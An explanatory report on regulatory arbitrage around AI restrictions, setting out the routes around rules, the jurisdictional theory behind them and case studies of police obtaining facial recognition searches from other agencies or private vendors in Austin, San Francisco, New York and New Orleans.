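# Regulatory arbitrage in AI: reaching restricted capabilities through other jurisdictions

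## What regulatory arbitrage is and why AI lends itself to it

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to avoid a stricter rule while still getting the result that lawmakers wanted to restrict. The city council of Austin, Texas, banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. In December 2022, an Austin detective emailed an officer in the suburb of Leander to ask for help identifying a suspect. Police in Leander still had access to Clearview AI, which compares a photograph with billions of images scraped from the web. Leander officers ran searches for their Austin colleagues and emailed back the faces that matched, as MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post*.

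Austin is the restricting jurisdiction here, meaning the city, state or country whose rule limits a capability. The email to Leander is a route, meaning a way for someone under a restriction to get the capability or its results from a source the rule doesn't cover.

### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary choice

The term "regulatory arbitrage" comes from writing on finance and tax. In 1997 the legal scholar Frank Partnoy applied it to deals designed to cut costs or make a profit from differences between laws. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) sets this definition beside a later one by the tax scholar Victor Fleischer. Fleischer wrote that arbitrage occurs when parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract printed in TaxProf Blog, 2010). His example is a company that would be best governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates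 in Bermuda to save tax, which changes the law that applies to it but not its business.

The Bermuda example is jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between the laws of two places. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences between legal categories, often within a single country, as when Uber treats its drivers as contractors. Routes to restricted AI capabilities often combine the two. For example, a company barred from buying a chip can rent time on one in another country, which changes both the jurisdiction and the legal category, from a purchase to a service.

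Evasion is breaking a rule that does apply, for example by smuggling or giving a false identity. The line between evasion and arbitrage is clearer in theory than in practice. Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique", but Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects that its practitioners disagree widely about how legal it is, and that a low chance of detection can make an illegal deal profitable. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined "avoision" for conduct that nobody can confidently place on either side of the line. The Austin email resembles arbitrage but probably broke the rule. Austin's resolution covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as use of the technology, and San Francisco's police department has conceded that similar requests by its own officers violated that city's ordinance.

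Ordinary use of a more permissive law is not regulatory arbitrage. A Leander detective who searches for a Leander suspect avoids no restriction, and neither does a company that has always worked under lenient rules and sells only to customers who live under them. Annelise Riles, whom Pollman quotes, writes that in arbitrage "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice". One test is therefore whether anyone would still take the detour if both places had the same rule. An Austin detective who could run the search in Austin would have no reason to write to Leander.

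Writers on AI policy often use "regulatory arbitrage" to describe what developers do. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax, with code and computation as the modern cargo. Customers can also go through other jurisdictions, and most of the routes around AI restrictions are ones that customers use.

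### The four elements of a restriction

Every restriction specifies, explicitly or implicitly, whom it binds, which act it forbids, which object it covers, and where it applies. Changing any one of these may mean the rule no longer applies.

The face recognition amendment considered by Berkeley City Council (2019) forbids the city manager, and anyone acting on the manager's behalf, to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it. The word "request" matters in a case like Austin's because an officer who asks a neighbouring town for a search breaks the rule before any answer arrives. If the amendment banned only "use", the officer could argue that only the neighbouring town had used the technology. The text deliberately exempts evidence in a specific investigation that may come from a face search, provided nobody intentionally solicited it.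 The amendment also binds only people who act for the city. San Francisco's ban has the same limit, and Smart Cities Dive noted when the city's supervisors approved it that federal agencies, private companies and private citizens could go on using the technology.

Location matters little in a rule of this sort, since a city can bind its own staff. It is central to export controls, under which the same chip may ship freely to one country but need a licence for another.

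Each of the main routes changes at least one of the four elements, and in each the result reaches the same hands as before.

- A partner agency: a police force outside the ban runs the search and sends back the result. Only the actor has changed.
- A private vendor: a company or non-profit holds the cameras or the software and the police receive what it finds, as in New Orleans, where The Marshall Project (2025) describes police use of a privately run system. The actor changes here as well.
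- Hardware abroad: a customer who may not import a chip rents time on one in a third country. The place is different, and so is the act, because nobody ships the customer anything.
- A model hosted abroad: a hosted model runs on the computers of its provider or of a cloud company, and people use it through an app or an API (a programming interface). The place of the computing changes while the user stays put.
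- A copied model: someone downloads open weights, model files that anyone can run without the developer's servers. This changes the object, since a rule about chips or about online services may not cover a file.
- A relocated company: a firm moves its headquarters, or sets up a subsidiary elsewhere, and a different legal person now does the work.

### Why AI is exposed

AI systems produce information, which can be sent over a network. A drug or a machine part has to be physically carried across the border, where an inspector can examine it. A face search takes in a photograph and returns a few faces, a language model takes in and returns text, and even a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months ends in a file. The chips and the model can therefore stay where they are lawful while people elsewhere send queries and receive answers. This is usually called remote access, which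 means using a computer or model over a network without possessing the hardware or the model file.

Older information businesses also took advantage of looser laws in other countries. Pollman recounts how the founders of Kazaa, a file-sharing service, fought a lawsuit in the Netherlands and then sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Facebook only had to rewrite its terms and conditions. Before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, it moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters, where privacy law was less strict.

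In one respect, AI is easier to regulate than file-sharing was. The strongest models need large data centres full of expensive chips, and few companies run such models, so a government at least knows which companies to deal with. Releasing a model's weights removes part of that advantage, because once the weights are public there is no provider to instruct.

Regulatory arbitrage in AI is also hard to detect. According to the defence lawyers, prosecutors and judges whom MacMillan interviewed, police generally treat a face match as an investigative lead rather than proof, so prosecutors in most places do not have to tell a defendant that an algorithm picked him out. Other AI output is similarly hard to trace, because text and code seldom show which country they were generated in.

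### Territory, nationality and effects

To regulate an activity beyond its border, a government needs an extraterritorial rule, one that binds people or conduct outside its territory, and a legal ground for making it. International law recognises several such grounds. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, lists some that matter little here, such as universal jurisdiction over piracy and genocide. Three matter most in economic regulation.

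Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders. This covers a data centre or a person using a computer in that state, but not a data centre in a neighbouring country.

A state can regulate its nationals even when they are abroad, on the view that they still owe obedience to its laws. A company's nationality is harder to determine. The United States sometimes goes by where a company is incorporated, sometimes by its principal place of business, and sometimes by both, so a firm can change its legal position by moving one and not the other. Some rules address this by tracing ownership up to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain, so that a subsidiary in Singapore falls under the same restriction as its headquarters in Beijing.

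The most flexible basis for jurisdiction is an effect within a state's territory. The American Law Institute's current summary of US foreign relations law, excerpted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, recognises a state's power over conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory", wherever the conduct happens. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement of this idea in 1911, writing that a state may punish someone who acts outside it but intends and causes harm inside it, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

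Most extraterritorial rules have trouble meeting that last condition. A country can make laws that apply to conduct abroad, but it can enforce them mainly within its own territory. Its officers may not investigate or arrest anyone in another country without that country's consent, and a US court may not seize property abroad to satisfy its own judgment. In practice, a rule affects a foreign provider to the extent that the provider has money, staff or customers within the regulator's reach, or needs something the regulator can withhold.

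Other governments also object to rules that reach beyond a state's borders. The International Law Commission (2006) found that in commercial law states have based jurisdiction mainly on nationality and effects. Applying the effects principle to conduct abroad has been controversial. When the United States widened its export regulations in 1982, the European Community protested that the measures were "unacceptable under international law". The legal test is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that nobody has said how weak that connection may be. He asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough. One could ask the same about a foreign data centre whose only American feature is its chips. Even so, states have moved towards wider claims. Kamminga (2020) quotes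 three judges of the International Court of Justice who saw a movement "towards bases of jurisdiction other than territoriality".

A city has none of this. It can bind its own employees and, as far as state law allows, regulate what happens inside its limits, but it cannot give orders to the next town's police.

### When a route is worth using

Fleischer's rule for deal planners is that restructuring is rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. Partnoy's discussion of expected sanctions supplies a second cost. Put together, they say that someone will use a route when

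V > C + p × F

where V is the value of the capability (over the best lawful substitute), C the cost of the route, p the probability of a penalty and F its size. For clean arbitrage p is close to zero, though a court may always read the rule differently from the planner. For evasion it is the main deterrent.

Take a company that values a restricted capability at $100,000 a year and has four ways to get it. All the figures are invented.

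| Way of getting the capability | Cost of the route (C) | Probability of a penalty (p) | Size of the penalty (F) | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted abroad | $20,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Hardware abroad | $45,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $55,000 |
| Relocated subsidiary | $90,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $95,000 |
| Smuggled chips (evasion) | $40,000 | 20% | $400,000 | $120,000 |

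The company uses the hosted model and is $70,000 better off. If the government then makes providers check their customers, and the probability of a penalty on that route rises to 50 percent, the route's expected cost rises to $120,000 and the company switches to hardware abroad. It pays $25,000 a year more than before and still has the capability. If the government closes the hardware route too, the company sets up the subsidiary, which leaves it $5,000 ahead. It gives up only when that route also closes, because smuggling costs more than the capability is worth.

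The combined effect of the rules therefore depends on the cheapest route still open. Closing only some routes still deters some users. A user who values the capability at $40,000 drops out when the first route closes, and one who values it at $60,000 drops out when the second does. But the users who remain are those who value the capability most, and in export control they may be the ones the government meant to stop.

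The same displacement happens in other industries. When Ireland cracked down on Apple's tax structure, the company moved its arrangement to Jersey. Partnoy cites an estimate that growing regulatory burdens on banks account for more than half of the recent growth in shadow banking, which is lending outside the regulated banks. He also cites a study of one capital-saving security, which found that banks constrained by capital requirements used such securities more than banks with capital to spare. However, substitutes can be worse than the original. Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central operator to sue, replaced the centralised service Napster after it failed, but Gnutella was slow and unstable, and lawful shops such as iTunes eventually overtook it and the other services of its generation. A good lawful alternative lowers V and can deter arbitrage as much as a penalty does.

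C includes more than fees. A company that moves must accept another jurisdiction's courts, investors and labour market along with the one law it wanted. Pollman calls this bundling and counts it among the main reasons arbitrage is not more common. Public anger can also add to C. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, citing among other things software that group companies had used to evade regulators elsewhere. Governments can lower C by loosening their rules as they compete internationally, which Lancieri examines in *AI regulation*. For a police officer, nearly all of these terms are zero. Sending an email is free, and San Francisco's police department faced no consequences from the city for its officers' requests, so even a plain violation passes the test.

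In financial arbitrage, a trader who buys in a cheap market and sells in an expensive one moves the two prices closer together, and the opportunity disappears. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect, and this difference matters for policy. In his example, a bank that holds a $100 share bears an extra $1 in capital costs, while a derivative with the same economic content costs it only an extra 50 cents. The 50-cent gap stays until someone changes the rule, however much anyone trades. By the same logic, a thousand searches through Leander do not make the next one harder.

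## Police forces that ask another agency to run a banned face search

The simplest way for police to get around a face recognition ban is to ask a force without one to run the search, as the Austin detective did by emailing Leander police.

### From photograph to case file

A detective starts with a picture of someone the police cannot name, often a still from a security camera, and sends it to an agency outside the ban. This may be a neighbouring police department, a county sheriff or a fusion centre (an office where federal, state and local agencies pool information). An officer there runs the picture through a face recognition system, which may search a county's jail booking photographs instead of the web images that Clearview uses. The officer picks the most likely match and sends back a photograph or a name. The detective then looks for other evidence against that person, for instance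 by showing a witness a set of photographs.

Police may leave a face search out of the case file and mention only the other evidence. Miami police who had used face recognition on protesters wrote in their arrest reports that they had identified the protesters by "investigative means", according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Police in Jacksonville left the technology out of their report on a man they arrested for selling $50 of cocaine. A search by an outside agency can be even harder to trace, because that agency holds any log of it.

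A detective can get a face search without asking for one. Police forces routinely circulate bulletins asking other forces whether anyone recognises a suspect. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said officers used such "be on the lookout" flyers to get photographs to agencies that could run them through face recognition software. Kennedy (2024) notes that this gives the sender plausible deniability.

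In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin to identify a man suspected of firing a gun, and the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the region's fusion centre, replied with a name from its own face recognition software. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the city's ban did not cover the centre, and that the centre runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. Once officers know that, sending the centre a bulletin has much the same effect as asking for a search. The police department said that several officers had recognised the man before the match arrived, and that it would not use such identifications in future.

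### What the records show

Most of what the public knows about direct requests comes from MacMillan's May 2024 investigation for the *Washington Post*, which drew on police documents from San Francisco and Austin. PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024) explains that some of the documents came through public records requests and others from people who shared them on condition of anonymity. MacMillan found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Austin police had received results from at least 13 searches, some of which led to arrests.

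The Austin searches went largely through Officer David Wilson of the Leander police. He was a recognised Clearview "influencer", and Austin officers wrote to him directly, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Clearview forbids its police customers to share access to their accounts, but Wilson didn't need to share his because he ran the searches himself. Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, promised to try to stop users from exporting results as well. That would make the route less convenient, but an officer could still give a name by telephone.

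In a letter to the city's Board of Supervisors, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) listed four requests by two officers. One request covered two separate crimes, which may be why the *Post* counted five.

- On 20 May 2020 an officer sent the fusion centre stills of a man suspected of robbing a woman by force.
- On 28 May 2020 the same officer sent it photographs from another robbery and from an assault on an elderly man.
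- On 17 June 2021 a second officer sent it footage of a stabbing.
- On 23 June 2021 the second officer sent the same footage to the police in neighbouring Daly City.

The first officer may not have known the rule, because the ban took effect in July 2019 but the department held its first training on it in September 2020. That excuse is weaker for the second officer, because the department had sent all its members a bulletin in January 2021 stating that they could not lawfully obtain face recognition results from anyone, inside or outside the city government, with very narrow exceptions. In the stabbing case, an ordinary method worked after the software had failed. A San Francisco officer recognised the suspect after three broadcast alerts, and prosecutors then filed charges.

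The records give a minimum count of searches, because they cannot capture requests made by telephone. The department's letter covers only searches that its officers requested. It omits the 2020 gun case, in which the fusion centre did find a match, so "no matches" describes the direct requests and not all the results San Francisco received from outside. In Austin, an arrest after a search does not prove that the match was correct or that detectives would have failed without it. The *Post* obtained documents from two large cities, so the other places with bans remain largely unexamined.

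Minneapolis gives a rough idea of how often police run face searches without a ban. Before the city passed its ban in February 2021, its police had used the county sheriff's system 237 times in five years, or about 47 times a year, according to county records cited in Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. San Francisco has about twice the population, but its police department admitted to only four or five requests in three and a half years. Its ban may well have stopped most searches, though it did not stop all of them. Unrecorded requests could also explain part of the gap, and the documents don't show how much each factor contributed.

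### Bans that police read as allowing outside results

San Francisco's police department accepted that its officers had broken the rule, but officials elsewhere have argued that their rules allow outside searches. In 2021 The Markup examined 17 local bans and found that officials in six cities believed police could still receive face recognition results from someone else: Pittsburgh, Madison, Alameda, and the Massachusetts cities of Boston, Northampton and Easthampton.

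Officials in cities with bans disagreed about whose face search results police could use. Easthampton's police spokesman said officers could use a match as evidence if it came from another police agency, but not from a business. A spokesman in Madison said police there could use results from businesses. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, thought her department could use both. In Boston, an aide to Michelle Wu, the councillor who wrote the ban, confirmed that police might have access through other agencies.

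In some cities, the wording of the ban plainly supports the police. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts "databases, programs, and technology regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ordinance under protest, told his colleagues at the time that it "does not stop facial recognition". Northampton's law supports the police less clearly. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that it forbids the city to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and contains no exception for results from outside. On his reading, an officer who spends even ten minutes following up another agency's match breaks the law.

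One reason a council that wanted a ban might leave such a gap is that police often cannot tell how a tip originated. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said that officers find it hard to make sure a tip did not come from a face search, and worried that police would ignore a rule that restricted outside information too tightly. A council can partly address this objection by forbidding officers to ask for a search and treating unrequested results separately.

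### Three laws compared

San Francisco's *Ordinance No. 286-19* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), Minneapolis's *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (Fletcher, 2021) and Maine's *Facial surveillance* (Maine Legislature, 2021) all set rules on face searches by outside agencies, but they differ on what an officer may ask for, what an officer may keep and what happens if the rules are broken.

| | San Francisco | Minneapolis | Maine |
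|---|---|---|---|
| Owning or acquiring a system | Forbidden, except for built-in functions that staff cannot delete and do not use | Forbidden, including contracts for access to someone else's system | Forbidden outside the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, with minor exceptions |
| Asking another agency for a search | No separate ban, but asking removes the excuse of accidental receipt | Forbidden if intentional or knowing | Forbidden, except through official channels |
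| Using a result | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional or knowing | Forbidden, except after a permitted search or as evidence about a specific crime |
| Receiving a result by accident | Allowed if the department logs it | Allowed, but staff must delete it and stop using it | No general rule |
| Exception for serious crime | None | None, though the council can add exceptions after a public hearing | Yes, with probable cause |
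| Evidence from a breach | No rule | Inadmissible in the city's own proceedings | Inadmissible before public bodies and officials |
| Lawsuits | Court orders after 30 days' notice, with legal fees for a plaintiff who wins | Court order after 30 days' notice, no damages under the ordinance | Court orders for anyone injured or aggrieved |
| Discipline | No rule in the enforcement section | Yes, for intentional breaches | Yes, from retraining to dismissal |

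San Francisco's wording is the least clear. It forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" information from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read narrowly, that last phrase could exclude a match from the fusion centre's own software, but two other clauses suggest a broader ban. One excuses accidental receipt only if the department did not "request or solicit" the information, a condition that would make little sense if outside matches were always allowed. The other lets departments use what outsiders gather with surveillance technology, except where the face recognition ban restricts it. The police department read the ban broadly in its 2021 bulletin.

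The list of forbidden acts also lacks the word "request", which Berkeley's amendment includes. None of the requests in the San Francisco police letter produced results, so an officer's lawyer could argue that nobody obtained any information and so the officers broke no rule. That argument would fail in Minneapolis and Maine, where the laws forbid the request itself.

Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* reports that the city's ordinance was meant to stop the police from going through the county sheriff's office, as they had in the past. A weakness of the ordinance is that its evidence rule covers only proceedings "under the City's jurisdiction". A disciplinary hearing at city hall would have to disregard an unlawful match, but a murder trial would not, because criminal trials take place in state courts, where the city has no say over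 what a judge admits.

Maine law, by contrast, lets police request a face search from another agency when they are investigating a serious crime and have probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed it. They may also request one to identify a dead, missing or endangered person. Serious crimes are mostly those punishable by a year or more in prison, though some lesser offences count. Requests within the state go to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles. The State Police handle requests to the FBI or another state's licensing agency, except in an emergency, when an officer may ask directly and report it afterwards. The Bureau and the State Police both keep logs, and the public can see the date, the requesting officer and department, the databases, the alleged offence, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. A match alone cannot justify an arrest or a search.

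A Maine detective may not ask a New Hampshire town police department with a Clearview account to run a search, because the department is not on Maine's list of permitted channels. But the statute lets police use "evidence that has been generated from a search" if it relates to a specific crime, and police could argue that this covers a match the New Hampshire officers volunteer. A court might reject that argument, since such a broad reading would make the rules on requests almost pointless.

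In San Francisco and Minneapolis, a plaintiff must give the city 30 days to correct a breach before suing. This requirement suits a continuing practice, such as an unapproved camera network, but is much less useful against a single emailed request. The San Francisco police told the supervisors about the May 2020 requests almost three years later, when nothing remained to correct. The advocacy group Secure Justice still sued the city in July 2024, alleging that unlawful face searches were more widespread than the police had admitted. The group's director, Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, said the department had ignored all his letters asking it to correct breaches, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

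### The New York fire department

New York City has no ban, but its police department has an internal policy that limits most face searches to arrest and parole photographs, and officers need special approval to go beyond them. A city fire marshal was not subject to that limit.

In April 2024 a young man allegedly threw an object at a pro-Israeli protester during a confrontation at Columbia University. Detectives wanted to identify him, and a fire marshal searched for him using the fire department's access to Clearview, which led to images from a high school graduation. The marshal then offered to get the man's driver's licence photograph if a detective could supply a name. The detective sent a name, date of birth and licence number, and the marshal replied "Bingo", according to emails quoted in the court's ruling and published by the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers defended the man.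 Police then put an altered version of the licence photograph in a line-up.

Judge Morales of the Manhattan criminal court dismissed the case, *People v. Zuhdi A.*, in June 2025 without needing to decide whether one city department may search on behalf of another.

internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* explains that the ruling rested on the prosecution's duties to share evidence and to be ready for trial on time. Prosecutors had not tried hard enough to obtain and disclose the two departments' records. But the judge also wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not".

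The case is therefore weak authority against asking another agency to run a search, because the same search might have survived if prosecutors had handed over the emails promptly. It does show that disclosure rules can act as a sanction when the ban itself has none, since a detective who hides an outside search now risks the whole prosecution. It also shows that police can get around a ban without crossing a border. Both departments belong to the same city, and the mayor could have bound both with one order.

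The Legal Aid Society found what looks like the same manoeuvre inside the police department. In one case the face recognition unit reported no match, and a detective uploaded a possible match a few hours later. Legal Aid says internal records show it came from a covert unit of the Intelligence Division, and it asked the department's inspector general to investigate where that unit gets its images. Legal Aid has also sued the fire department for its facial recognition records. In the society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*, one of its lawyers argues that the arrangement let the police sidestep the POST Act, a city law that requires them to disclose their surveillance tools. The police revised their face recognition policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to that act, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

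### The silver platter doctrine

American courts dealt with a similar arrangement long before face recognition. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence that federal officers had seized in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The rule did not yet cover state police, so federal courts would admit evidence that state officers had found in an unlawful search and given to federal agents. This became known as the silver platter doctrine, after Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1949 of evidence that state authorities turn over "on a silver platter".

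The doctrine did not cover searches in which a federal officer was involved, because those counted as federal searches. In *Gambino v. United States* (1927), the Court went further and excluded evidence that New York state troopers had seized solely to help a federal prosecution, although no federal officer had directed them.

*Elkins v. United States* (1960) ended the doctrine. Oregon police had found wiretapping equipment in a search that state courts held unlawful. Federal agents obtained the equipment, and federal prosecutors used it to convict two men. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that federal courts must exclude evidence from a state search that would have violated the Fourth Amendment if federal officers had carried it out. Justice Potter Stewart reasoned that it makes no difference to the victim of an unlawful search which government employs the officer. He also thought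 the old rule gave federal agents a reason to encourage state police to break the law.

Stewart's point about incentives applies to face recognition too. If Austin's police can use whatever Leander sends, Austin's ban gives them a reason to build ties with Leander's police. The legal holding in *Elkins* fits poorly, however, because the officers who searched in that case had themselves acted unlawfully, whereas Leander's officers are free to use Clearview. Courts have also generally not treated a face search of a lawfully obtained photograph as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to exclude evidence from an arrest that broke state law but satisfied the Fourth Amendment, so courts are unlikely to exclude evidence because police broke a city ordinance.

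State courts have faced a closer parallel, in which officers lawfully gather evidence under a looser standard and prosecutors offer it where the standard is stricter. In *State v. Mollica* (1989), New Jersey's supreme court allowed such evidence from federal officers as long as they had not acted as agents of the state police. Under that test, a direct request like the Austin detective's would count against the prosecution, but an unprompted reply to a bulletin probably would not. Oregon's supreme court was stricter in *State v. Davis* (1992), requiring evidence in an Oregon prosecution to meet the state constitution's standard wherever officers had gathered it. Both courts were applying state constitutions, so a legislature that wants the same result for face searches has to write it into the statute, as Maine did.

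Defendants sometimes win on other grounds. A judge in Cleveland excluded evidence in a murder case because police had based a search warrant on a Clearview facial recognition match, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. No ban was involved, and prosecutors appealed.

### The police case for sharing

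Police who defend outside searches point first to the victims. The San Francisco requests concerned robberies, an assault on an elderly man and a stabbing. Sena told The Markup that the worst thing he could do was "hold onto a potential match", and that his centre's job was to find criminals whatever city they were in. An officer who must disregard a violent suspect's likely name could face hard questions if the suspect attacks someone else.

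Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a reason to keep facial recognition available. In New Orleans, reported homicides rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal its ban because "technology is needed to solve these crimes", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). The Minneapolis police chief, Medaria Arradondo, complained that the council had not consulted him, although the ACLU of Minnesota said it had raised the subject with him in quarterly meetings.

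The argument is strongest for grave crimes with no other leads, but not all the known requests fit that description. New York's fire marshal helped in what became a misdemeanour case about a protest. Moving the search to another agency also does not reduce the errors that led many councils to pass bans. By May 2024 the *Post* had counted at least seven Americans wrongly arrested after face searches, six of them Black. More cases have followed, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says they were looking for a man of 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

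Maine's statute suggests that much of the disagreement is about how searches are controlled. The State Police helped negotiate it, and both chambers passed it unanimously, as the ACLU of Maine reported. Detectives there can get a face search when investigating a stabbing without asking a friend in another town, and the public can see that they did. But Maine permits searches that San Francisco and Minneapolis forbid, and people who think the technology is too unreliable or too intrusive for any police use will not accept that.

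### Which bans remain in late 2026

The main bans remain, and legislators have done little to close this gap. San Francisco's code still forbids the use of face recognition or information from it. In March 2024, voters loosened the city's wider surveillance rules by passing Proposition E, which lets police try out new technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Proposition E left the face recognition ban in place, and the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the trial period does not cover face recognition, although some reports took it to. The measure did not ban police from asking other agencies to run searches or add a rule on evidence.

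Maine had not amended its statute as of January 2026. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a 2026 campaign page, lists San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis as cities that have passed bans. New York's council had two bills before it this year that would restrict biometric surveillance, which suggests that the fire department case has not yet led to a ban there.

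Several other governments have loosened their restrictions. Vermont amended its near-total ban in 2021 to allow searches in investigations of child sex crimes. In 2022 New Orleans relaxed its ban to let police request searches for violent crimes, and Virginia replaced its restrictions with rules that let local police use approved systems. These changes reduce arbitrage in one sense, since a detective who may lawfully run a search has no reason to ask another agency to do it.

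Milwaukee's police department has stopped using face recognition, but cases that involved earlier searches are still before the courts, as Blake (2026) reported in September in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present*.

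## Private vendors and federal agencies that hold what a city has banned

The Austin detective had to request his search, and a city council can forbid its officers to make such requests. That is less effective when a private group or a federal agency owns the cameras and software, because the city's ban doesn't apply to the owner, who may send police a name without being asked. The best-documented example is in New Orleans.

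### The official channel in New Orleans

In 2022, New Orleans relaxed its ban on facial recognition to let police use the technology only for violent crimes that had already happened, and only as a last resort. The department had no system of its own, so officers sent requests to the state's fusion centre, at the Louisiana State Police headquarters. Police also had to give the council quarterly figures on their requests and any arrests that followed, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The sponsors had wanted a judge to approve each request, but dropped the idea after the city's criminal court judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them.

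New Orleans police used this channel for facial recognition 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023 and made no arrests as a result, according to a council consultant's figures reported in Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Five searches suggested a name, and two of those matches were wrong. An audit described in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* found one useful match in 19 requests. Police complained that the process took too long.

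### How Project NOLA's alerts reached officers

Meanwhile Project NOLA, a non-profit, was running a much faster system in the French Quarter. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the group in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, whose owners pay a fee to take part. Lagarde says he added live facial recognition in 2022, and about 200 of the cameras now have it, according to WWNO's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

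The software compares every face that passes these cameras with "hot lists" of about 250 people. Lagarde explained in Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) that he or another supervisor enters a person's details when the authorities publicly announce that they want that person for a felony. He also takes requests from police agencies and adds people on his own initiative if he believes they are involved in serious crime. On busy days the system produces hundreds of hits. Until April 2025, a mobile app automatically sent city officers the name and location of a possible match.

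In May 2025 Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer revealed the arrangement in the *Washington Post*. They counted more than 200 cameras and at least 34 arrests since early 2023 in which the alerts had played a part. In at least four of those arrests, the person was charged only with nonviolent offences. The police had left these arrests out of their reports to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. The public could not use records requests to get the missing information from Project NOLA, because public records laws do not cover private operators.

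The 34 arrests through the private route and none through the official one are hard to compare, because the two routes did different jobs. The fusion centre tried to identify unknown people in photographs, whereas Project NOLA mostly looked for people police had already identified and wanted to find. Police might also have caught some of the 34 without an alert. Still, an officer who saw the two totals would have had little reason to fill in the form for the official route.

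### The pause and the unrequested tips

A police spokesman initially told the *Post* that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" its officers' use of AI connected with the cameras, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Lagarde said police could not search the network directly or add suspects to the list in real time. Neither statement settles whether officers broke the 2022 ordinance, which governs police use of facial recognition regardless of who owns the equipment. In *Project Dystopia* (2025), Tsion Agaro of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called the alerts a clear violation.

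Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025, after the *Post* had begun asking questions but before it published. She later told a council committee that the alerts had probably violated the ordinance, but she still wanted them back. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she cited the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day and the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail in May.

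The suspension mostly changed how police received the information. During the search for the escaped inmates, Project NOLA's staff still received alerts and passed locations to police by phone call and text message, according to Reason. Kirkpatrick said the ordinance allowed the use of facial recognition in the manhunt. In December 2025, Lagarde told WWNO that he still kept track of whom the department was looking for and sent it "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted them.

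A police announcement that names a wanted man therefore works much as San Francisco's bulletins did. No officer asks for a face search, but Project NOLA runs one continuously and calls the police if it finds him.

### A proposal to legalise the alerts

In mid-2025 two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance to authorise live facial recognition. It would have covered missing persons and 49 offences, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). Police could have contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system, and would have had to report on its use. Kirkpatrick preferred a city system, arguing that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise".

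The ACLU asked the council for a moratorium and an investigation, and the council turned to the city's Office of the Independent Police Monitor. The office questioned officers and met Lagarde, according to its *Monthly Community Report* (2025). Council member J.P. Morrell publicly opposed the ordinance, and Thomas withdrew it on 21 August 2025. Thomas's mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed more study, as did a new state law on immigration enforcement.

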